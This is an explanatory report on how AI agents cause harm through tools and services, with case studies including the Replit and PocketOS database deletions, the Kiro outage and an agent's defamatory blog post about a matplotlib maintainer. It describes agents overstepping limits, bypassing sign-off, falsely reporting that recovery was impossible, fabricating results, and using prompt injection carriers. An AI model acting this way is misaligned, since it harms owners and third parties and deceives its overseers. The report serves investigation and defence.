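# Harm caused by deployed AI agents through tools, email and APIs, and how to investigate it

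## How an AI agent acts through tools and what counts as an incident

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. The tools may search files, run commands, send email, query a database or make a payment, so the model's output can change someone's accounts or records. Companies and individuals now use agents to write software, answer customers, manage mail and buy goods. Some agents have deleted data, published material without approval or taken services offline.

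An investigator wants to know whether and when the model caused the harm. This is difficult because a model only produces text. Other software, a set of permissions and a service run by another company stand between that text and a deleted message, and any of these could have changed or blocked the action. For example, suppose a user tells an email agent to "tidy my inbox" but "leave anything from clients alone", and an hour later a client's signed contract is gone.

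### The agent loop

The typed request is a small part of what the model receives. The harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, first assembles a longer text called the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the prompt used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This prompt contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on permissions, some facts about the local computer and, last, the user's message. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. For the inbox agent, the tool descriptions would cover functions such as search, archive, delete and send.

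The model then returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". Suppose the model returns a call to search for messages older than a year. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again with the longer prompt. The search has found 3,000 messages, and the model now returns a call to delete them. The harness passes this call to the email service with a credential, a digital token that authorises the agent to use the account. The service checks the token, deletes the messages and reports success. The loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

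An investigator should not take that closing message as an account of what the agent did, because it is generated text like the rest. The tool calls and their results are better evidence. Who holds them, and when, depends on where the tool runs. If the deployer (the firm or person who puts the agent to work) executes the tools in its own code, it can inspect every request before running it. Anthropic also runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and these operations have usually finished before the deployer's application receives any record of them.

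Text in an agent's prompt can make it go wrong even when every tool works correctly. Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads, which the agent follows as if it were an instruction. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs as carriers, and notes that an agent can act on the planted text immediately. For example, one of the 3,000 messages might contain a line telling email assistants to delete contracts.

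Context compaction can make an agent lose instructions without any attacker involved. The prompt grows with every pass through the loop, but the model can take in only a limited amount of text. Once a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces the earlier content with a shorter list of items that represents it. Li and colleagues warn that such shortening can silently drop a safety instruction. An instruction such as "leave anything from clients alone" could be lost this way. Part of the compacted record in Codex is encrypted, as Bolin explains, so an investigator may not be able to read in the log which instructions survived.

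### Where a person can approve or stop the action

Before the run, the user can limit possible damage by choosing which tools and permissions the agent gets. During the run, the harness can hold a tool call until a person approves it, the service can require further approval, and the user can interrupt the loop. Afterwards, the user may be able to undo an action, for example by restoring deleted mail if it went to the trash.

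The sentence about clients is a much weaker control than any of these. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 publicly documented incidents, describes a prohibition in a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others, rather than a boundary. In Codex, a message in the prompt describes the permissions to the model, while a sandbox, a restricted environment, limits what shell commands can do. But the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, must enforce their own limits, and an email tool added this way would sit outside the sandbox.

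Approval steps can fail in several ways. An agent can skip the step, or the designers may have left it out for the one operation that mattered. An agent can also act with the authority of the person who was supposed to review its actions. Wang and colleagues give the example of Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which in December 2025 took on an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took down a cloud service in mainland China for about 13 hours. People also stop reading what they approve. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two specialists at the US standards agency, calls this consent fatigue and compares it to attacks in which someone sends login prompts until the victim taps "allow".

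Interrupting the agent is no more reliable. When an agent began deleting the inbox of an alignment director at Meta, the stop commands she sent from a phone had no effect. She had to get to her computer to end the process, and by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

An approval recorded in a log is evidence that somebody clicked, but it is rather weak evidence that they understood the action. The fact that a user did not interrupt the agent does not show that they were content.

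### Whose authority the agent uses

The email service deleted the contract because the token allowed it. Most web services issue such tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application access to an account without sharing the password. Google's published list of Gmail permissions includes one that lets an application read, compose and send mail, but not permanently delete it without going through the trash. A broader permission also allows that kind of deletion, and developers are supposed to request it only if their application needs it. The developer's choice between the two determines whether the agent can delete the contract permanently or only move it to the trash. With either permission, the agent can also email every client in the user's name, although the user only asked it to tidy the inbox.

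In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that this breadth is built into OAuth, because a permission covers a type of action but not its particulars. If a user asks an agent to send Bob $100, the bank can check only whether the agent may make transfers. It isn't told what amount or recipient the user approved, so a transfer of another sum to someone else looks equally legitimate. Finer permissions do not solve the problem, because they multiply quickly and cannot express a task such as "transfer a quarter of my balance". In their view, asking the user to confirm every call doesn't solve it either, because users respond by turning on automatic approval.

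Their alternative is for each server to work out from the user's task exactly which calls to expect, and to ask the user about any others. In their tests, this method allowed all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. But it assumes that the task is unambiguous. "Tidy my inbox" doesn't specify which messages the agent may delete, so a server would have no exact list of deletions to check against.

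Agents often get even broader access because it is convenient. According to NIST, people commonly give agents their own passwords, and developers give them long-lived keys to a whole service. Many users also run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, which lets the agents do almost anything the users can. Some agents also choose more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports a test across 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents did so in over 30% of cases.

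If the agent used the user's own credentials, the service's log may show only the user's account, so an investigator can't tell from the log whether the agent or the user acted. An agent can also cause harm with valid credentials, without anyone breaking in. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, and it may disclose salaries to colleagues who have no right to see them.

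### Incidents and near misses

The most widely used definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define it as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

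- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The accompanying notes define these words more broadly than usual. Harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation, while damage to an individual's reputation falls under rights. Harm to health includes psychological harm. So the missing contract is an incident if it costs the user money, and a defamatory email from the same agent would be one even without financial loss.

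The definition does not require a malfunction. It covers harm from use, so an agent that worked exactly as its developer intended can still be involved in an incident. The definition also sets no minimum size of harm, although laws set higher thresholds for a "serious" incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies the same idea to agents, defining an incident as an event in which the use of an AI agent directly or indirectly causes harm.

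Suppose instead that the user had come back early and stopped the deletion before it reached the contract. That would be a near miss, an event that could plausibly have led to harm but did not. The OECD counts near misses as "AI hazards", a term that also covers features of a system's design and surroundings. An investigator needs to distinguish events from surroundings, so "hazard" below means only a feature of the agent's surroundings that makes an ordinary action harmful, such as a test suite that uses the live database.

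The distinction between actual and potential harm affects which events count as incidents. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Ezell and colleagues analyse it as an incident, but in their account researchers found and reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it. Under the OECD wording, it is a hazard unless an attacker had already used it against someone.

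### Sorting incidents by effect, cause and victim

One way to sort incidents is by their effects. An agent may lose data, send a message, make a commitment, expose information or stop a service. The inbox agent, for example, could delete the contract, write to the client, accept the client's new price, forward the file to a stranger, or change a setting so that mail no longer arrives.

Incidents can be sorted by what caused the agent's action. Ezell and colleagues distinguish system factors (training, standing instructions, the harness), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent reads) and cognitive errors (visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts). They don't claim that agents think as people do, and they concede that system and contextual factors can overlap. Governments have their own scheme. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026)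 and five partner agencies issued joint guidance in May 2026, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

Wang and colleagues look for the cause between the agent and the people around it. They coded their 695 incidents into 12 failure modes:

| Stage | Failure modes |
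|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role; unclear provenance; limited visibility; insufficient control; boundary violation |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected; no timely intervention; intervention or handoff failure; no effective repair |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift; overextension of delegated authority; unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency |

One incident can show several modes. The missing contract is a boundary violation, since the agent did something the user had ruled out, but it also involves limited visibility and possibly no effective repair. Boundary violation was the most frequent mode in the corpus, with 261 cases. That count is weak evidence about tool-using agents, because the user took part at every step in 453 of the 695 incidents, and many of these concern chatbots and companion apps. The corpus also includes only incidents that reached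 public repositories.

The third approach is based on who was harmed. In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) object that safety tests mostly cover criminals using an agent against third parties, and leave out agents that damage their own "owner", the entity that deploys the agent, grants it access and is responsible for its actions. They propose eight categories of owner harm, and the table lists each beside the nearest effect.

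| Owner-harm category | What happens | Nearest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Credential leak | The agent gives away passwords, keys or tokens | Information exposed |
| Infrastructure exposure | The agent reveals or misconfigures networks or cloud policies | Information exposed, or a new weakness |
| Privacy exposure | The agent sends personal or confidential data to outsiders | Information exposed |
| Inner circle leak | The agent reveals client lists, merger talks or similar secrets | Information exposed |
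| Asset destruction | The agent irreversibly deletes or corrupts data | Data lost |
| Exfiltration via tools | Data leaves through a tool the agent may legitimately use | Information exposed |
| Hijacking | An attacker gains lasting control of the agent | Any |
| Unauthorised autonomy | The agent acts without the human confirmation it needed | Any |

The list usefully shows how many ways a secret can leak, but it doesn't sort its categories by a single principle. Hijacking and unauthorised autonomy describe how an action came about, and either could end in lost data or an unwanted payment. The examples also differ in kind, since those for Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot are attacks that security researchers showed to be possible, while the one for unauthorised autonomy is an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a refund.

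The person harmed is not always the agent's owner. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waitlist while exploring a booking system, then reported that it could not restore the place. That member had no connection with the agent or its user. Even the lost contract may hurt the user, an employer and the client, so it is hard to classify incidents by victim.

It is better to start with the effect than with the cause, mainly because the effect is usually known first. Investigators know on day one that the contract is missing, but they still have to establish whether a planted instruction, a compacted prompt or a poor choice by the model led to the deletion. Filing the report under "prompt injection" at the outset assumes the answer. Public accounts seldom include the logs needed to identify the cause. The effect also determines what to do in the meantime, since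 restoring a backup, retracting an email and revoking a leaked key are different jobs.

Classifying incidents by harm can group together events with different causes. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes of the same self-driving vehicle that caused similar injuries, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. Two cases of an emptied inbox can have equally different causes. The cause therefore needs a separate entry, which the investigator leaves blank until there is enough evidence to fill it in.

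## Deleted data and broken services

The first accounts of an incident can be wrong about its effect as well as its cause. In two widely reported cases, an agent deleted a company's live database, and the company at first saw no way to recover the data but later got it back.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit runs a platform where people build software by telling an agent what they want, a practice called vibe coding. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, a community for software companies that he founded, and posting about the project on X. On 18 July he announced that the agent had deleted the entire database. That was day 9 of the project, since TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* puts 13 July at day 4.

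The project was under a code freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing. In its own account, SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but these were only text in the conversation, and SaaStr found no way to enforce a freeze within Replit. The agent also did not have to find a password or key. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit apps then used one database for previews, testing and live use, so an agent working on the app could also reach the real data. Lemkin's team had not realised this.

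After some database queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that destroyed the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked". According to Fortune (2025), the agent itself gave that explanation when Lemkin questioned it. Like an agent's closing message, this explanation is weak evidence of the cause.

The agent also told Lemkin, falsely, that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data manually. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that returns an app and its database to an earlier checkpoint. Press reports called the agent's statements a cover-up, and SFist (2025) adds that the agent fabricated reports and user data. SaaStr explains the claim about recovery more simply, saying that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Either way, the claim could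 have done more damage than the deletion, because a user who believes it may stop looking for a backup. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged it.

The remaining harm was mostly lost time. The app was a demo, although it held real data. Heise online reports that about 100 hours of work were wasted and that Lemkin was to receive compensation.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes within 72 hours. Replit would give each app separate databases for development and production (the live version that customers use) and restrict the agent to the development database by default. It would also make restoring easier, let the agent consult the internal documentation, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. In October, Replit (2025) began keeping deleted databases for seven days so that its support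 staff could restore them.

Separating the databases is the most important of these changes, because the lack of separation let a bad command delete live data. Replit's current documentation describes separate databases as the normal arrangement for published apps. The planning mode, as SaaStr notes, lets a user talk to the agent safely during a freeze, but it doesn't seem to enforce the freeze.

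### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of how the company lost its database. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026. Crane's post supports this date, since he wrote on a Saturday that it happened "yesterday afternoon", and he calls 23 April the day before the deletion. Some news reports put it a day later.

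The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that did not match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data.

To do this, the agent needed a token for Railway's API, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. As in the Kiro outage, the agent acted with far more authority than its task required. It sent a single request containing the name of the delete operation and the volume's identifier, and Railway's API carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database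 and its backups. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had put written rules against this sort of action in the project's configuration, and Cursor adds its own standing safety instructions. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, its reply quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user explicitly requests them. (Git is a program that records changes to code.) Read literally, that rule did not cover a request to a cloud company's API. Crane calls the reply a confession, but it is text generated after the event, like the Replit agent's talk of panic.

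The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest.

*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes a post from that Sunday in which Crane reported that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out about the deletion. Cooper confirmed this to ABC News. The 30 minutes exclude the time between the deletion and Cooper finding out. Crane had tried to alert him on X within ten minutes of the deletion.

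Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that PocketOS has all its data again. Railway keeps offsite copies of every customer's data in case of disaster, whether or not the customer has set up backups. The agent's request had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, so Crane's first post honestly reported what a customer could see but was wrong about what data still existed.

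The post had more than 6.8 million views by 29 April, and its account of the harm has persisted. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a page in its incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, still lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. The 30-hour figure seems to be the time between the deletion and Crane's post. The harm is better described as about two days of disruption and a large amount of emergency work. Neither company has reported any permanent loss. Late recovery isn't unusual in such cases. After a Claude Code agent deleted DataTalks.Club's database, Amazon's cloud service restored it within 24 hours, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

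Crane and Railway had opposing interests (Crane had already contacted lawyers), so the points they agree on are fairly secure. They agree on the request, the stored token and the missing delay. However, Crane claims that every Railway token is in effect a master key, while Abdelwahab lists narrower ones that work only for a single workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab does concede that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave more access than the job needed.

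The hazard existed before the agent deleted PocketOS's data. Deletions made in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but those made through the API took effect immediately. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer tried to fix a fault by deleting one of two volumes through the API and picked the wrong one. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told the customer that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard.

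Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the PocketOS deletion, extends the 48-hour period to the API. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how it presents tokens. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article contains no reply from either.

### What 290 public reports describe

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the operating-systems conference SOSP, gives a better picture of what usually goes wrong than two famous cases can. It covers 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing the files on a user's computer. Of these, 205 come from GitHub, where developers publish code and report faults, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers left out duplicates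 and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output.

The reports fall into three groups: 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (someone demonstrated a way to attack), and 83 weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated effect). The damage figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits together, so they mix harm that occurred with harm that someone only showed to be possible.

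Overwriting was the most common kind of damage (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%). An overwritten file still exists, but the agent may have emptied it or replaced its contents with placeholder code. In 42% of cases, the damage extended beyond the agent's project to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords.

Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved permanent loss (23% total, 17% partial), 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. These outcomes are worse than those for Replit and PocketOS, perhaps because a hosting company keeps copies that its customers don't know about, while a personal computer may have none. Typical losses were personal files without a backup and work not yet saved to git.

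The agents' own messages were little help in finding the damage. In 68% of the cases where their reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had happened. They apologised in 21% and made false statements in 11%, for example by inventing test results or recovery steps. Most users (83%) noticed the harm at once, but the share is probably lower for agent damage in general, because people can only report harm they have noticed.

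### Causes in the model, the harness and the user

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports, including those that described weaknesses. The totals below add up to far more than 290 because one report can have several causes.

| Where the cause lay | Reports | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130); instruction not followed (56); prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Failure of a guardrail (147); policy too rigid for the task (130) |
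| User | 105 | Automatic approval switched on (80); approval request that did not show the effect (31) |

An agent may pursue the wrong goal, such as deleting files that it should have archived, or it may go too far. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. In 28 of the 56 cases of unfollowed instructions, context compaction had removed the instruction from the prompt, so a more obedient model alone would not have solved the problem.

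A policy that is too loose permits the damage, while one that is too strict stops ordinary work, and the user turns it off. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Consent fatigue has a similar result, so a cause listed under "user" often originates in the harness.

The harness has the highest count, but this doesn't show that harnesses are usually more to blame than models. The 83 weaknesses probably raise its total, because a hole in a guardrail counts as a harness failure even if no agent has ever gone through it. The overlap is the more useful result. The Replit and PocketOS incidents fall outside the study's subject because the data was stored on remote services, but they fit the same pattern. In both, the agent did something nobody had asked for, and nothing around it prevented the damage.

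### How often agents touch files they were not asked to touch

Public reports can't show how common such behaviour is, because hardly anyone reports a session in which nothing went wrong. A benchmark can measure this, at least for its own tasks. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) presents about 7,400 coding tasks that check what else an agent did while it worked. After each run, a program compares the project's files with the originals and records whether the agent created, changed or deleted any file without being asked.

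Agents seldom changed or deleted unrelated files when the task was to write a function. No combination of agent and model changed an unrelated file in more than 3.2% of tasks, or deleted one in more than 0.5%. Claude Code, running the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, changed unrelated files in 1% of tasks and deleted none. Smaller intrusions were more common. GPT-5, running in the open-source agent OpenHands, altered the description that came with the function in 59% of tasks.

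The rates were much higher when the task was to manage files. In some of these tasks, the agent had to delete a particular file or find and remove one that did not belong. In others, it had to move a function from one file to another. For OpenHands and smolagents, another open-source agent, the table shows the share of tasks in which each did something to a file without being asked.

| Agent and model | Created a file | Changed a file | Deleted a file |
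|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 24.0% |
| smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.5% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| smolagents, Qwen-Coder-30B | 1.0% | 2.0% | 17.5% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 16.5% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 12.5% | 17.0% |
| OpenHands, Qwen-Coder-30B | 6.5% | 21.5% | 8.5% |

The last column is not an estimate for coding work in general, because an agent that is already deleting and moving things has more chances to remove the wrong one. The models also date from 2025, and current ones may do better. Both the agent and the model made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash deleted files it should have left alone about twice as often in OpenHands as in smolagents.

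Do and colleagues conclude that the agents misuse their tools rather than lack knowledge, and that better prompts will therefore not solve the problem. Their remedy, CODE-KIT, gives an agent purpose-built tools and written guidelines. It cut total misbehaviour by 52% in smolagents and by 32% in OpenHands, and the agents also completed more of their tasks. Because CODE-KIT combines tools with guidelines, it is unclear from these totals how much of the improvement came from the tools alone.

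### Why a filter cannot judge a command by its text

Many harnesses try to stop dangerous commands with a filter that compares the text of each command with a list of patterns, then allows the command, blocks it or asks the user. Five of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues examined come with such a list. OpenCode's has 10 rules and Claude Code's has about 150.

A command's text usually names a program, but what the program does depends on things outside the text. For example, "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code is in the file setup.py, which may install a library in one project and overwrite the user's settings in another. The text given to the filter is the same in both cases. Commands that look quite different can also delete the same file. Predicting a command's effect would almost require running it, because the effect depends on what is in the script, what other programs the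 script starts, and which files are on the computer at that moment.

The request that deleted PocketOS's volume is an easier case, because a filter could have matched the name of the delete operation in it. But the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which didn't show whether the volume held test data or three months of car bookings.

A person who reads an approval request has the same problem, because the request generally shows the command but not its effect. Codex asked a user to approve several lines of code for a small text replacement, and most of those lines were checks and error messages. A sandbox is more effective because it limits which files a command can reach, however the command is written. But it does not protect the files inside the sandbox, and it sometimes blocks legitimate work such as running tests. The harness then offers to rerun the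 command without the sandbox.

### Holding changes until the user accepts them

Zhong and colleagues propose letting the command run and deciding afterwards, when its effects are visible. They built YoloFS, a layer of software between the agent and the computer's files. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without approvals.) When the agent opens a file to change it, YoloFS copies the file and applies the changes to the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as deleted but leaves the original in place. The agent sees the altered version and continues as normal.

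At the end of the session, the user gets a list of the files that the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted. The user, but not the agent, can then commit the changes, which applies them to the real files, or abort, which discards them.

YoloFS also shows the agent which files each command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to the state before that command and try another way. The abandoned changes stay in YoloFS's record, which would be useful to an investigator.

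This method, called staging, cannot undo a leak, such as an agent reading a password. YoloFS therefore pauses the agent and asks the user when the agent tries to open a file that the user's rules don't cover. It denies access if the user does not answer in time.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks and accepted the changes as normal in the other three. In one of those three, a deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original folder, which the agent took for part of deployment. With YoloFS, the real files were still intact in all 11 tasks, so a user could have rejected the changes.

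The experiment did not show whether a user would have done so, because no people took part and a program answered every permission request with "allow". The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes an unexpected deletion easy to spot. After a long session with hundreds of changed files, people might accept the final list as carelessly as they now accept individual commands.

A second test measured how much the method interferes with routine work, using 112 tasks that each involved a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file. With YoloFS, Claude Code completed 99% of the tasks and waited for the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 times without it. Codex completed all the tasks and also waited 0.4 times per task. These counts cover only interruptions that hold up the agent, not the time a user spends on the final review.

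YoloFS protects files on the user's own computer. It could not have held back the request to Railway, because that deletion took place on Railway's machines, and only the company that runs a service can delay what happens there. Railway's 48-hour rule now delays the deletion of volumes. Railway's dashboard also stages changes until the user deploys them.

That staging may have saved a customer's database in May 2026. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto reported that Railway's own agent, while investigating a crash, said it had erased the volume and created a new one. The customer had no backup. Railway's automated support replied that the customer's screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded". If that reading is correct, the agent reported a deletion that did not take place.

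## Messages, publications and disclosures nobody approved

PocketOS got its data back because Railway had kept another copy. But when an agent sends a message or exposes a file, extra copies make the harm harder to repair. Even after deleting the original, the agent's owner may not know who has read or saved it.

Four kinds of event often get lumped together here, although they harm different people.

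| What the agent does | Who is usually harmed | Why a correction doesn't undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a message to the wrong person | The owner, and anyone the message is about | The sender can't remove it from a stranger's mailbox |
| Sends a message nobody wanted sent | The recipient | The recipient has already dealt with it, and an apology is one more message |
| Publishes something without permission | The person or community it concerns, often a third party | Readers, search engines and other programs may have copied it |
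| Opens or exposes private information | Whoever the information is about or belongs to | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone |

An unwanted message is one the agent should not have sent to anyone, and a misdirected message is one that would have been fine if sent to a different recipient. A public post can do harm without revealing a secret, and an agent can open private files without sending anything. One event may combine several of these problems.

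### Messages to the wrong person

Suppose the inbox agent forwards the signed contract to another client with a similar name. That client now knows the first client's prices, and the user can only ask them to delete the email.

It is hard to tell how often agents send messages, publish material or disclose information without approval. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected public reports of agent incidents and rebuilt many of them offline. It attributes 25 of the 199 incidents eligible for rebuilding to a "wrong target", but that category also covers wrong databases, file paths and amounts of money.

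A message may also leak even though the agent addressed it correctly. In one reconstructed case, the agent sends mail through an add-on server that secretly copies every message to a hidden recipient. The OpenAI model GPT-5.6-luna leaked mail this way in all 30 repeated sessions. Wang, Alam and colleagues acknowledge that such a result measures the server more than the model, because any email the agent sends will leak. The agent's tool call might show only the correct address, so an investigator also needs the mail server's records.

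### Unsolicited email from the AI Village

AI Village is a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, in which several agents use computers and a shared group chat to pursue open-ended goals. On 22 December 2025, the organisers gave the agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness. According to the project's own record, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails thanking developers and educators.

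One of the agents' messages reached Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, on Christmas Day. Pike was furious, and the programmer Simon Willison then investigated using the project's public replays of each agent's actions. Two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, also complained. The agents then wrote internal documents about consent and built an opt-in prototype.

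The organisers' message to the agents is public, so it is fairly clear how much people directed them. The organisers chose the goal, and by their account the agents then worked almost entirely on their own. The agents did roughly what they had been asked to do, and the harm fell on the recipients. One email does little harm, but an agent can write to hundreds of people almost as easily as to one.

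According to Gizmodo, Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, conceded that Pike had had "a strong negative experience" but defended the experiment as a way to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. The recipients had not agreed to take part. Real people also received messages during a UK government test, so even tests can affect outsiders.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request (a proposed code change) that offered a minor performance improvement. Willison (2026) writes that the request was clearly AI-generated and that the account seemed to run on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. According to PC Gamer, Shambaugh closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors.

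The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. The post's web address contains the date 11 February, the words "gatekeeping in open source" and Shambaugh's full name. The post accused him of prejudice. Shambaugh called it an angry hit piece that disparaged his character and tried to damage his reputation.

Shambaugh had no connection with the agent's owner and had only done a routine part of his volunteer work. The damage to his reputation alone makes the case an incident under the OECD definition.

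Deleting the post might not end the harm. In a passage quoted on the blog jmason.ie (2026), Shambaugh expects that a person who found the post by searching for his name would be confused, but would hopefully ask him about it or look up the exchange on GitHub. He is less sure what another agent would do. An agent that screens job applicants might include the accusation in a summary without checking it.

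In its coverage of the case, the technology news site Ars Technica published quotations that Shambaugh had never written, then admitted that someone had used AI to fabricate them. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that a chatbot invented the quotations when it could not open his blog, which blocks AI agents. It is therefore worth checking any quotation from him about the case against his blog.

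The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In a post copied on Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh relays the operator's explanation. The operator said they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh notes that the operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

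The human operator chose the agent's purpose, gave it the means to publish, and left it running for six days after it had caused harm. That delay is evidence that the operator tolerated the agent's conduct or wasn't paying attention. None of this establishes whether the operator ordered the attack or read it before publication.

The same arrangement makes the operator's account hard to check, because each provider would have at most part of the record and the most complete log is probably on the operator's own machine. The arrangement also left Shambaugh with no named person he could ask to take the post down.

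### Thousands of edits to a German wiki

OpenAI's agents have also published without permission. Researchers documented more than 15,000 edits by these agents to DseWiki, a German-language coding site, since mid-May 2026. The agents had used wikis as improvised message boards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). OpenAI learned of this weeks before Reuters reported it but did not disclose it. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents*, the company said it had considered the case similar to misbehaviour it had already described.

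This kind of post is easier to remove than the one about Shambaugh, because wikis usually keep earlier versions of each page. But someone still has to find the edits and separate them from genuine ones, and on a community site volunteers tend to do that work.

### Screenshots in public repositories

Coding agents may publish internal material as a by-product of ordinary work. In September 2026, the security company Glow reported in *PixelLeak* that developers' agents had exposed on GitHub more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations, including one of the world's largest technology companies and a frontier AI lab.

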